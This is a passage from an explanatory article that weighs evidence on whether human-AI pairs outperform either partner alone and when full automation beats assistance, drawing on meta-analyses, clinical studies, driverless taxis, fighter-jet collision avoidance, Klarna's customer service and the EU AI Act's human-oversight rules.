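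The experimenters could tell whether the pair had beaten the program only because they also ran the program alone. The trial of an AI drafting assistant for patent lawyers had no such comparison, so it could show that lawyers did better with the assistant than without it (augmentation), but not that the pair outperformed both the lawyers and the assistant working alone (synergy). Augmentation may still be the right measure where the law or safety rules out using the machine alone.

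### Results from hundreds of experiments

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI, provides the largest body of evidence. AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and add new studies as they appear. The October 2026 release pools 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of the results come with a test of the AI alone.

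The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so the meta-analysis converts each result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (pair's average score − comparison's average score) ÷ standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. Suppose 50 people working alone average 60 marks on a test, 50 people with an AI system average 68, and the standard deviation is 15. For groups of this size J is about 0.99, so g is 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the system would score higher than about 70 per cent of the people without it.

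The actual average for augmentation was also 0.53. Synergy compares the pair with the person or the machine, whichever did better alone, and its average was −0.35. The pairs usually did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the person and the machine. The same team's 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found much the same.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
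|---|---|---|
| Results on augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average augmentation | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Results on synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Average synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses have almost no studies in common, which makes their agreement more convincing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2026 synergy figure runs from −0.52 to −0.18, so the average is clearly negative. Its size is less certain, because it shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues removed 8 unusual experiments out of 54. Also, when person and machine are evenly matched, luck helps to decide which one scores higher, so using the higher score as the baseline tends to slightly overstate how well the better one performs alone. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

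Some human-machine pairs did much better than the average and others much worse, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or firm. About 93 per cent of the variation in the augmentation results, and 94 per cent in the synergy results, reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was +0.46 when people alone were better than the machine alone, and −0.54 when the machine was better. The researchers who ran the hotel-review experiment also had people identify birds in photographs, using the same design and an AI program that was again right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

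### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

When a person reviews a machine's answers, the pair outperforms the machine alone only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. The person can change the score only by correcting an error, which adds one right answer, or by replacing a right answer with a wrong one, which takes one away.

Let a be the share of cases the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Then

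pair's accuracy = a(1 − s) + c(1 − a).

This is greater than a when c(1 − a) > sa, or

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a).

In this invented example, a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A person checking its answers corrects 30 per cent of its 100 errors, which adds 30 right answers, but wrongly changes 5 per cent of its 900 right answers, which removes 45. The pair gets 885 right, 15 fewer than the machine alone. The pair would match the machine alone if the person wrongly changed only 30 of the 900, or 3.3 per cent. The next table shows the results for the same person with a worse machine and a better one.

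| Machine alone, out of 1,000 | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Pair | Break-even spoilage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 90 | 35 | 755 | 12.9% |
| 900 | 30 | 45 | 885 | 3.3% |
| 980 | 6 | 49 | 937 | 0.6% |

To improve on the machine that is right 90 per cent of the time, the person has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, and with the best machine, more than 49 times as likely. A better machine therefore makes synergy harder to achieve even if the person's judgement and attitude to the machine stay the same.

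This can't explain the difference between the birds and the hotel reviews, because both programs were right 73 per cent of the time. With the birds, people and the program together scored 17 percentage points higher than the program alone, which was wrong in 27 per cent of cases, so people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. With the reviews, people introduced more errors than they corrected. They could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for overruling the program.

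The count gives all mistakes equal weight. If the errors the person corrects are more than one and a half times as harmful as those the person introduces, the pair that gets 885 right does less harm than the machine that gets 900 right. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where a person who prevents a few very serious mistakes may be worth having even if average accuracy falls.

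### Seven studies of doctors

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a formal version of this condition. Human correction holds if the machine is more likely to be wrong than right when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person. Algorithmic correction holds if the person is more likely to be wrong than right when they disagree and the final decision follows the machine. If the pair never changes an answer on which person and machine already agree, it achieves synergy, meaning it outperforms either one alone, exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is also more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because it then implies algorithmic correction.

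They tested the theory on seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns of the table are derived from their counts.

| Task | Doctors alone | Machine alone | Pair | Machine's errors corrected | Its right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |
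| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |

The pairs outperformed either partner alone in the first three studies, where the doctors were slightly more accurate than the machine, but not in the other four, where the machine was more accurate. In the X-ray study, the doctors also changed some diagnoses that the machine had agreed with. These changes made 16 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, but the doctors gained so much on the cases where they and the machine had disagreed that the pair still came out well ahead.

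Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors in the four failures did worse than the machine mainly because they stuck to their own mistakes. When they had started with the wrong diagnosis and the machine was right, they accepted its advice only 16 to 41 per cent of the time. Campagner and colleagues interpret the failures differently, as a "dominance trap", a form of automation bias in which people come to rely too much on a strong machine and correct it less. But in those four studies, doctors who had started with the right diagnosis and then saw wrong advice kept the right diagnosis 85 to 91 per cent of the time.

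In the colorectal study, by contrast, doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis for wrong advice 36 per cent of the time but accepted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, and doctor and machine together did better than either alone. Months of using a strong machine might still make people less willing to disagree with it. To show that, researchers would have to give similar doctors machines of different strengths and follow them for months. All four failures also involved simulated AI advice, while two of the three successes involved real systems.

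Other data confirm that people often refuse good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The AI's objections were right more often than wrong, and in 1,000 cases people would have rejected about 139 good corrections and accepted about 26 bad ones.

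### Combining independent judgements

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, a designer could remove that decision. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who also judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

When two people and a machine decide by majority vote, the machine is overruled only if both people disagree with it. Suppose each person is right 80 per cent of the time and everyone's errors are independent. The two people will then correct 64 per cent of the machine's errors (0.8 × 0.8) and overturn 4 per cent of its right answers (0.2 × 0.2). At that ratio of 16 to 1, the vote is more accurate than the machine alone if the machine's accuracy is below 16 ÷ 17, or about 94 per cent. If each person is right 70 per cent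 of the time, the limit drops to about 84 per cent.

Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using the recorded judgements in their ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. But where advised people had done worse than the AI alone, the vote only narrowed the gap. Errors also weren't independent. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person sided with the first only 47 per cent of the time, probably because these were difficult cases.

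The comparison also slightly favours the vote over advice, because the vote uses a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. A hospital with that much extra staff time could also get a second opinion for the doctor who receives advice.

Researchers from the same Max Planck institute in Berlin had found clearer synergy in medicine. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used 2,133 written descriptions of patients and more than 40,000 diagnoses by doctors. They gave the same descriptions to five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each doctor or model ranked possible diagnoses, and a computer combined the lists. It gave each doctor and model a weight based on past accuracy, divided that weight by a diagnosis's position on their list, and added up the results for each diagnosis. For example, if a doctor with a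 weight of 1 put pneumonia second and a model with a weight of 1.2 put it first, pneumonia scored 0.5 + 1.2, or 1.7.

Combining one doctor with one model gave better results than either alone, and larger mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models. This happened even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30 to 38 per cent of the time. The models resembled one another more than they resembled the doctors, especially in their mistakes, so adding a doctor often helped more than adding another model.

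Two things about this study favoured synergy. No doctor had to decide whether to trust a machine, because nobody saw the machine's answer before giving their own. The questions were also open-ended, with thousands of possible diagnoses. Two contributors who are both wrong will often name different diseases, whereas in a yes-or-no decision their wrong answers would always match. A diagnosis that appears on both lists is therefore probably correct.

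The gains in a real clinic would probably be smaller. The platform's editors may have picked cases for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues describe their improvement as an upper bound. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a doctor can add less to a newer model that misses fewer diagnoses.

How much a person can add to a machine's performance depends on whether the two make different mistakes, and often they don't. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who believes that an AI system's predictions are somewhat informative but doesn't know how good they are. They prove that if the system's errors tend to go in the opposite direction from the forecaster's, a cautious adjustment towards its predictions is guaranteed to help. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the adjustment is guaranteed to help only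 when the system is good enough, and the forecaster poor enough, to make up for it. They then compared human and AI predictions on real forecasting questions and found that the errors mostly went in the same direction. Telling the AI to look for factors that others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

Their guarantee concerns improvement on the person alone, so even negatively correlated errors wouldn't ensure that the pair also outperforms the machine. People may also misread agreement. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia because of a shadow on an X-ray, and a machine flags pneumonia because of the same shadow. The doctor may treat the machine's result as fresh evidence and become too confident. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that when the overlap in evidence is high enough, someone who double-counts it can become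 less accurate with a stronger AI.

### Conversations with AI

Most experiments on advice show people an answer that they can only accept or reject. A chatbot user can also ask for the reasoning, question a step or try a different approach. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others while chatting with either GPT-4o or a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

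People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent and Llama alone got 39 per cent. Chatting with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and chatting with Llama raised it by about 16. Llama alone did worse than people alone, so people can't have improved just by copying its answers. They also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

Riedl and Weidmann use "synergy" more broadly than Vaccaro and colleagues do, to mean any gain that comes from the joint process rather than from either party's own contribution. Their gains of 16 and 24 points are over the person alone, so they are augmentation in the usual sense, as are the changes they report in individual answers. With GPT-4o, people went from wrong to right on 29 per cent of questions and from right to wrong on 8.6 per cent. These figures don't show that people working with the AI outperformed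 the AI alone.

People with GPT-4o also did better on average than GPT-4o alone, which would be synergy in the strict sense, but this result depends on how the model is tested. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which collected the data, tested the models both by requiring a single-letter answer and by letting them write freely, as a chatbot normally does. When GPT-4o could write freely, it did well on mathematics, and significantly better than the people using it. One reason is that users often described the problem incompletely, while the model working alone received the full question and all the answer options. Requiring only a letter makes the model's score alone too low, so working together seems to add more than it did.

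Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment with 1,621 people who received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. The pairs did well when the AI was right, but did worse than people alone on every question it got wrong. This suggests that conversation helps people recover from an AI's errors, although the two experiments also used different questions and AI systems. A more convincing test would give two groups the same questions and the same model, and let only one group talk to it.

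Some people also seem to be better than others at working with AI, and they aren't always the people who do best alone. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34. People whose messages took account of what the AI did and didn't know got better replies. Training might therefore help people achieve more with the same system, but the study didn't test any training, and such messages may be a sign that someone was already good at using chatbots.

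In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. On the questions that people and AI answered together, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents and made a final choice. These teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 5.5 per cent of cases, they reached a correct answer that neither the players nor the agents had given at first, so no rule for choosing between the initial answers could have produced it.

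The organisers had the questions written so that people and machines would find different ones hard. The tournament is therefore good evidence that synergy is possible when strengths differ, but not that people's and machines' strengths differ this much in ordinary work. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, even these players failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time.

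### Giving each a different part of the task

A person can help without overruling the machine by doing a separate part of the task. In the 2026 meta-analysis, augmentation and synergy were both greater when the person and the AI did different parts of the work.

Suppose an insurance claim takes two steps, reading the documents and judging whether the policy covers the loss, and both have to be right. To use invented numbers, the machine reads correctly 99 per cent of the time and judges correctly 80 per cent, while the person reads correctly 90 per cent and judges correctly 95 per cent.

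| Who reads | Who judges | Claims handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Machine | 79% |
| Person | Person | 86% |
| Machine | Person | 94% |

The pair gets 94 per cent of claims right even though neither checks the other's work. The calculation assumes that errors in the two steps are independent and that the person can judge a claim just as well without reading the documents. The second assumption is doubtful, since a claims handler reading the documents may notice something odd that a summary would leave out.

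The evidence for dividing the work is promising but thin. In 2024, only three of the more than 100 experiments had assigned parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial loss. The 2026 result for synergy is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and they treat this result as a hypothesis for future experiments. Researchers may also have divided the work mainly in tasks where people and machines already had different strengths.

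A division of labour also has to change as machines improve. If a new model judged claims correctly 97 per cent of the time, the machine alone would handle 96 per cent of them correctly, and the insurer would lose accuracy by leaving the judging to a person.

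## When does full automation work better than assistance?

If an insurer keeps a person on a job that a machine does better, it pays for that person and gets more mistakes. This is the main argument against the assistive principle. People also slow the work down, and they can be a poor backup when the machine fails. Planting faults for them to catch and training them in simulators can help, but on this view the designer is paying to fix a problem caused by keeping the person.

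Four conditions favour removing the operator:

| Condition | Why it counts against a human operator |
|---|---|
| The system must act faster than a person can respond | The operator's approval or correction comes too late |
| The machine is clearly more accurate | The operator's changes tend to make the result worse |
| The machine can fail safely by itself | The system doesn't need a human backup |
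| Supervision is too dull to sustain | The operator stops watching |

Dull supervision, a need for speed and the ability to fail safely are not equally strong reasons for full automation. Dull supervision is a good reason to change the operator's job but a weaker reason to remove the operator, since even a bored one may notice a problem. A need for speed rules a person out only for the action that has to be fast. The ability to fail safely matters most where a person could still help, because a machine without it will eventually need someone to step in.

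### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. A pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls the aircraft up just before it would hit the ground.

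The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The highest published count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and each save depends on a judgement that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious.

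The alternative is to warn the pilot, who then has to pull up. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses about 600 feet every second. If the pilot takes two seconds to hear the warning, understand it and react, the aircraft falls another 1,200 feet before it starts to recover. The warning therefore has to come earlier than an automatic pull-up would. It will often be a false alarm, because a pilot who is diving on purpose may be about to recover anyway. An automatic system can wait longer. One of the design rules listed by Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, is that the system should activate only when it has to.

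Auto GCAS does not replace the pilot, though. The pilot does all the ordinary flying and can override the system, as Defence Blog notes, but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. This is close to what Fitts and colleagues wanted in 1951, which was for machines to monitor people. It also fits Bainbridge's view that failures which unfold within seconds need an automatic response. The system is a strong argument for fully automating one manoeuvre, but it gives little evidence about whether fighters need pilots.

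It also took a long time to reach them. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, the technology dates from the mid-1980s, when aircraft couldn't store enough data to use it in service. The Air Force fitted it to its fighters nearly 30 years later. The Pentagon finally agreed because losing fewer aircraft would save money.

### Driverless taxis

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes their crash record alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

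| Type of crash | Driverless taxis | Expected with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's researchers compiled the benchmark using methods they published in peer-reviewed journals. They used police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the taxis operate, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. The taxi crash data come from reports that federal rules require Waymo to file. Other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis.

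One adjustment clearly favours Waymo. People don't report every crash to the police, so its researchers assumed that 32 per cent of injury crashes were missing from the human figures and raised the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the taxis' rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower. The researchers didn't apply this correction to the figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

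The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90 per cent fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain against them.

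The taxis' advantage was smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. At junctions, they had 15 compared with an expected 404. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of the rear-end collisions may have been human drivers running into the taxis.

Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. The most important gap is in the data on deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to only about three deaths over the distance the taxis have covered. Waymo accepts that this is too few to judge whether its taxis reduce deaths. The cities in the data also get hardly any snow.

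The taxis can still request information from a remote worker when they encounter something unusual. This reverses the usual form of assistance, since the person helps while the machine drives.

Another company's experience shows that failing safely is hard. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024. Waymo's record is therefore evidence about Waymo's system in particular.

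### Why partial automation may be the worst choice

Waymo's crash rate can't be compared with the rate for cars that need a supervising driver, because nobody has published a comparable figure. The federal order that covers Waymo also requires US carmakers to report serious crashes that happen with partial automation switched on. It doesn't require them to report how many miles people drive with it on, so the crash counts can't be turned into rates. Tesla publishes its own rates, but it defines a crash differently, and its drivers choose when to use the system.

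The best independent evidence on partial automation comes from insurance and crash records. In 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that simpler aids such as automatic braking already prevented.

Some engineers think cars like these are worse than either ordinary or driverless ones. Lu and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Frank Flemisch and others, who call the middle of the scale an "uncanny valley". As the car improves, the driver has to correct it less often and pays less attention. The number of crashes depends on both:

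crashes = errors the car makes × share of errors the driver misses.

With invented numbers, this can produce a valley.

| Car's errors per million miles | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

If a car's errors fall from 100 to 10 but the driver becomes 20 times as likely to miss each one, crashes double. But a driver can't miss more than 100 per cent of the errors, so a good enough car will be safer even if the driver is asleep. This drop in safety occurs only if the driver's attention falls faster than the car improves, and the insurance studies didn't find that partial automation made crashes more common. They give more support to the claim that supervision adds little than to the claim that it is the worst option.

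In 2013 the Google project that later became Waymo lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded people using their phones, putting on make-up and falling asleep, so the project gave up on driver assistance and worked on cars that wouldn't need a driver.

Crash investigations show how human supervision of automation can fail. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration described 211 crashes in which a Tesla using its Autopilot system hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Thirteen of the crashes were fatal. Calculating how often supervision fails would also require the number of miles driven on Autopilot.

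Level 3 cars let the driver look away but may require them to take over again. In principle this suits human abilities better, since drivers don't have to watch a road where nothing is happening. But few carmakers have sold such cars. Audi announced a Level 3 system for traffic jams in 2017 and abandoned it in 2020 without releasing it. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, but left it out of the updated S-Class in January 2026, reportedly because demand was low and development was expensive. Other Level 3 projects are continuing. China approved two models in December 2025, for limited use in Beijing and Chongqing, and General Motors has announced an American one for 2028.

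There are too few of these cars to provide a useful crash record, and their slow progress seems partly due to commercial reasons. The early systems worked mainly in slow motorway traffic, so buyers paid a lot for something they could seldom use. International rules also require the car to stop itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, usually after about 10 seconds. Some drivers in the simulator experiments needed longer than that when there was no emergency. A maker that can get a car to stop itself safely has done much of the work needed to remove the driver.

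### Diagnosis by machine

Doctors usually have time to think and their work is rarely dull, so the case for full automation in medicine rests on accuracy alone. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that questions a simulated patient and orders tests one step at a time. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. Generalist physicians worked through the same kinds of case and could use reference materials.

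| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard, from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, explains how the hard cases work. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. A language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the doctor or system asks for it. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct because the treatment would be largely the same. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles, which include listing likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading theory and objecting to unnecessary expense.

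This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, because choosing what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. But none of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients get better by themselves, false alarms could lead to a lot of needless tests and treatment. The simulation also left out pain, risk and the chance that a patient gets worse while waiting for results, though it did include the price of tests.

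The simulated patients were also unusually easy to question. The model with access to the case file answered in clear clinical language, while a real patient may forget a symptom, play it down or be too ill to speak. If someone ordered a test that the original doctors never ran, the model made up a plausible result. Doctors found problems with only eight of the 508 answers they checked, but a plausible result might not match what the test would have shown.

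The doctors were also at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues recruited only generalists, who would normally refer such puzzling cases to a specialist. In the 2025 version, they also had to work without search engines, and averaged 20 per cent accuracy. The 2026 study allowed textbooks and the internet, as KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports, and the system was still more than twice as accurate. The emergency cases partly address the complaint about rare diseases, and the gap in accuracy on those cases is smaller but still large.

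A separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, tested an OpenAI model on the cases of real emergency patients in Boston. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at several points between the patients' arrival and their admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Using real cases answers some doubts about tests on invented patients. But the hospital had already treated these people, so the model relied on information that staff had gathered, and its answers didn't affect anyone's care.

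EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that Microsoft's simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft next plans to test its diagnostic system on triage (deciding who needs care first) in emergency waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

The accuracy results are strong enough that a hospital now needs a reason to let generalists diagnose difficult cases without a diagnostic system. Removing the doctor is a bigger step, because the system has no safe fallback comparable to a self-driving car pulling over. If the system declines to decide, the patient is still ill and someone has to examine them.

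### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of going too far in replacing people with automation. It stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023. By May 2024 its chatbot was helping with two-thirds of customer-service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year.

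In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes his plan for staff who would log in from home when they wanted to work, much as Uber drivers do. He hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through contractors.

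Klarna's use of those contractors shows that it had never fully automated its customer service. CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* argues that it didn't give up the chatbot either. In June 2025 Siemiatkowski told an audience in London both that AI had cut the company's costs and that Klarna would offer human service as a treat for valued customers (Davis, 2025, *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*). Klarna's account is hard to check, because a fall in quality could mean that the chatbot gave wrong answers or that customers disliked talking to it.

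Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, and said a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were answering phones to keep up. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying it hadn't properly considered everything relevant and that the jobs weren't redundant.

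Tesla filled its Model 3 production line with robots and then fell far behind its targets. In April 2018 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said the company had removed a complicated network of conveyor belts that didn't work, and called the excessive automation his mistake.

### Why some replacements last

The driverless taxis and Auto GCAS do narrower jobs than the systems that companies had to cut back. Auto GCAS carries out one manoeuvre. Waymo chooses the cities its taxis serve and can keep them out of places they can't handle. A customer-service bot has to deal with whatever customers bring, including disputes and mistakes that nobody planned for. Easy requests may make up two-thirds of all requests but much less than two-thirds of the work.

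| System | Needs to act faster than a person? | Clearly more accurate? | Can it fail safely without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes, in its one task | Mostly, since the pilot is usually still flying |
| Waymo's taxis | Sometimes | Yes, judged by injury crashes | Usually, by stopping |
| MAI-DxO | Rarely | Yes, in simulations | No |
| Klarna's chatbot | No | Not shown | No, it has to pass the customer to someone |

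The companies in the two groups also measured different things. Waymo counts injuries per mile against a human benchmark. Klarna's early announcements were about the number of requests, speed and cost, and a chatbot can do well on all three without solving customers' problems. Commonwealth Bank counted calls and apparently got the count wrong. Crashes are also harder to overlook than chatbot failures, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot may just take their business elsewhere.

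This comparison is biased because reversals make news more often than successful replacements do, so a list of companies that brought people back can't show how often replacement fails. Lifts, for example, once had operators, and few people now think about their absence. Automatic lifts meet most of the conditions, since they do one simple job, can stop safely and would be very dull to supervise.

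The reversals weren't necessarily disasters, either. Klarna could hire people again within months, and a customer who waits too long for a refund suffers less than a patient with the wrong diagnosis. A company may reasonably discover what a chatbot can't do by giving it too much work, if the company can still recruit people who know the work. The Finnish accountants had more trouble because much of the knowledge had gone by the time their company took the software away. A hospital that stopped training diagnosticians would take many years to replace them, so it should want much better evidence than Klarna had before it stops training them.

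## Does keeping a human decision-maker keep anyone accountable?

A hospital might keep a doctor in charge of diagnosis even if software did it more accurately, because somebody has to answer for the result. If the diagnosis is wrong, the patient can complain to a regulator, sue, or ask the doctor to explain it. Legislators often require a person to make or approve important decisions for the same reason.

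A court can ask an official why they refused a claim. The official can also show mercy or make an exception, for example by accepting a late benefit claim because the claimant was in hospital. And if the official was negligent, someone can be held legally liable.

An official can usefully explain a decision only if they knew the reasons for it, and can make an exception only if they have the authority to depart from the machine's recommendation. Liability doesn't require a human operator. For example, someone injured by a driverless taxi can sue the company that runs it.

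### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses claims for public benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

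Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid was imperfect and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for this problem as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems). The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer sets the workload and deadlines that can lead people to stop checking.

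The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention giving them time, although a court might decide that "support" includes it. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

The strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

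These duties don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

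Other governments are making broader commitments. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham proposes four guardrails, one of which is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. The others concern openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors.

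Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself with little human direction, which is very different from an official approving benefit claims. But in both cases, a promise of human control means nothing unless somebody notices the problem in time and can act on it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

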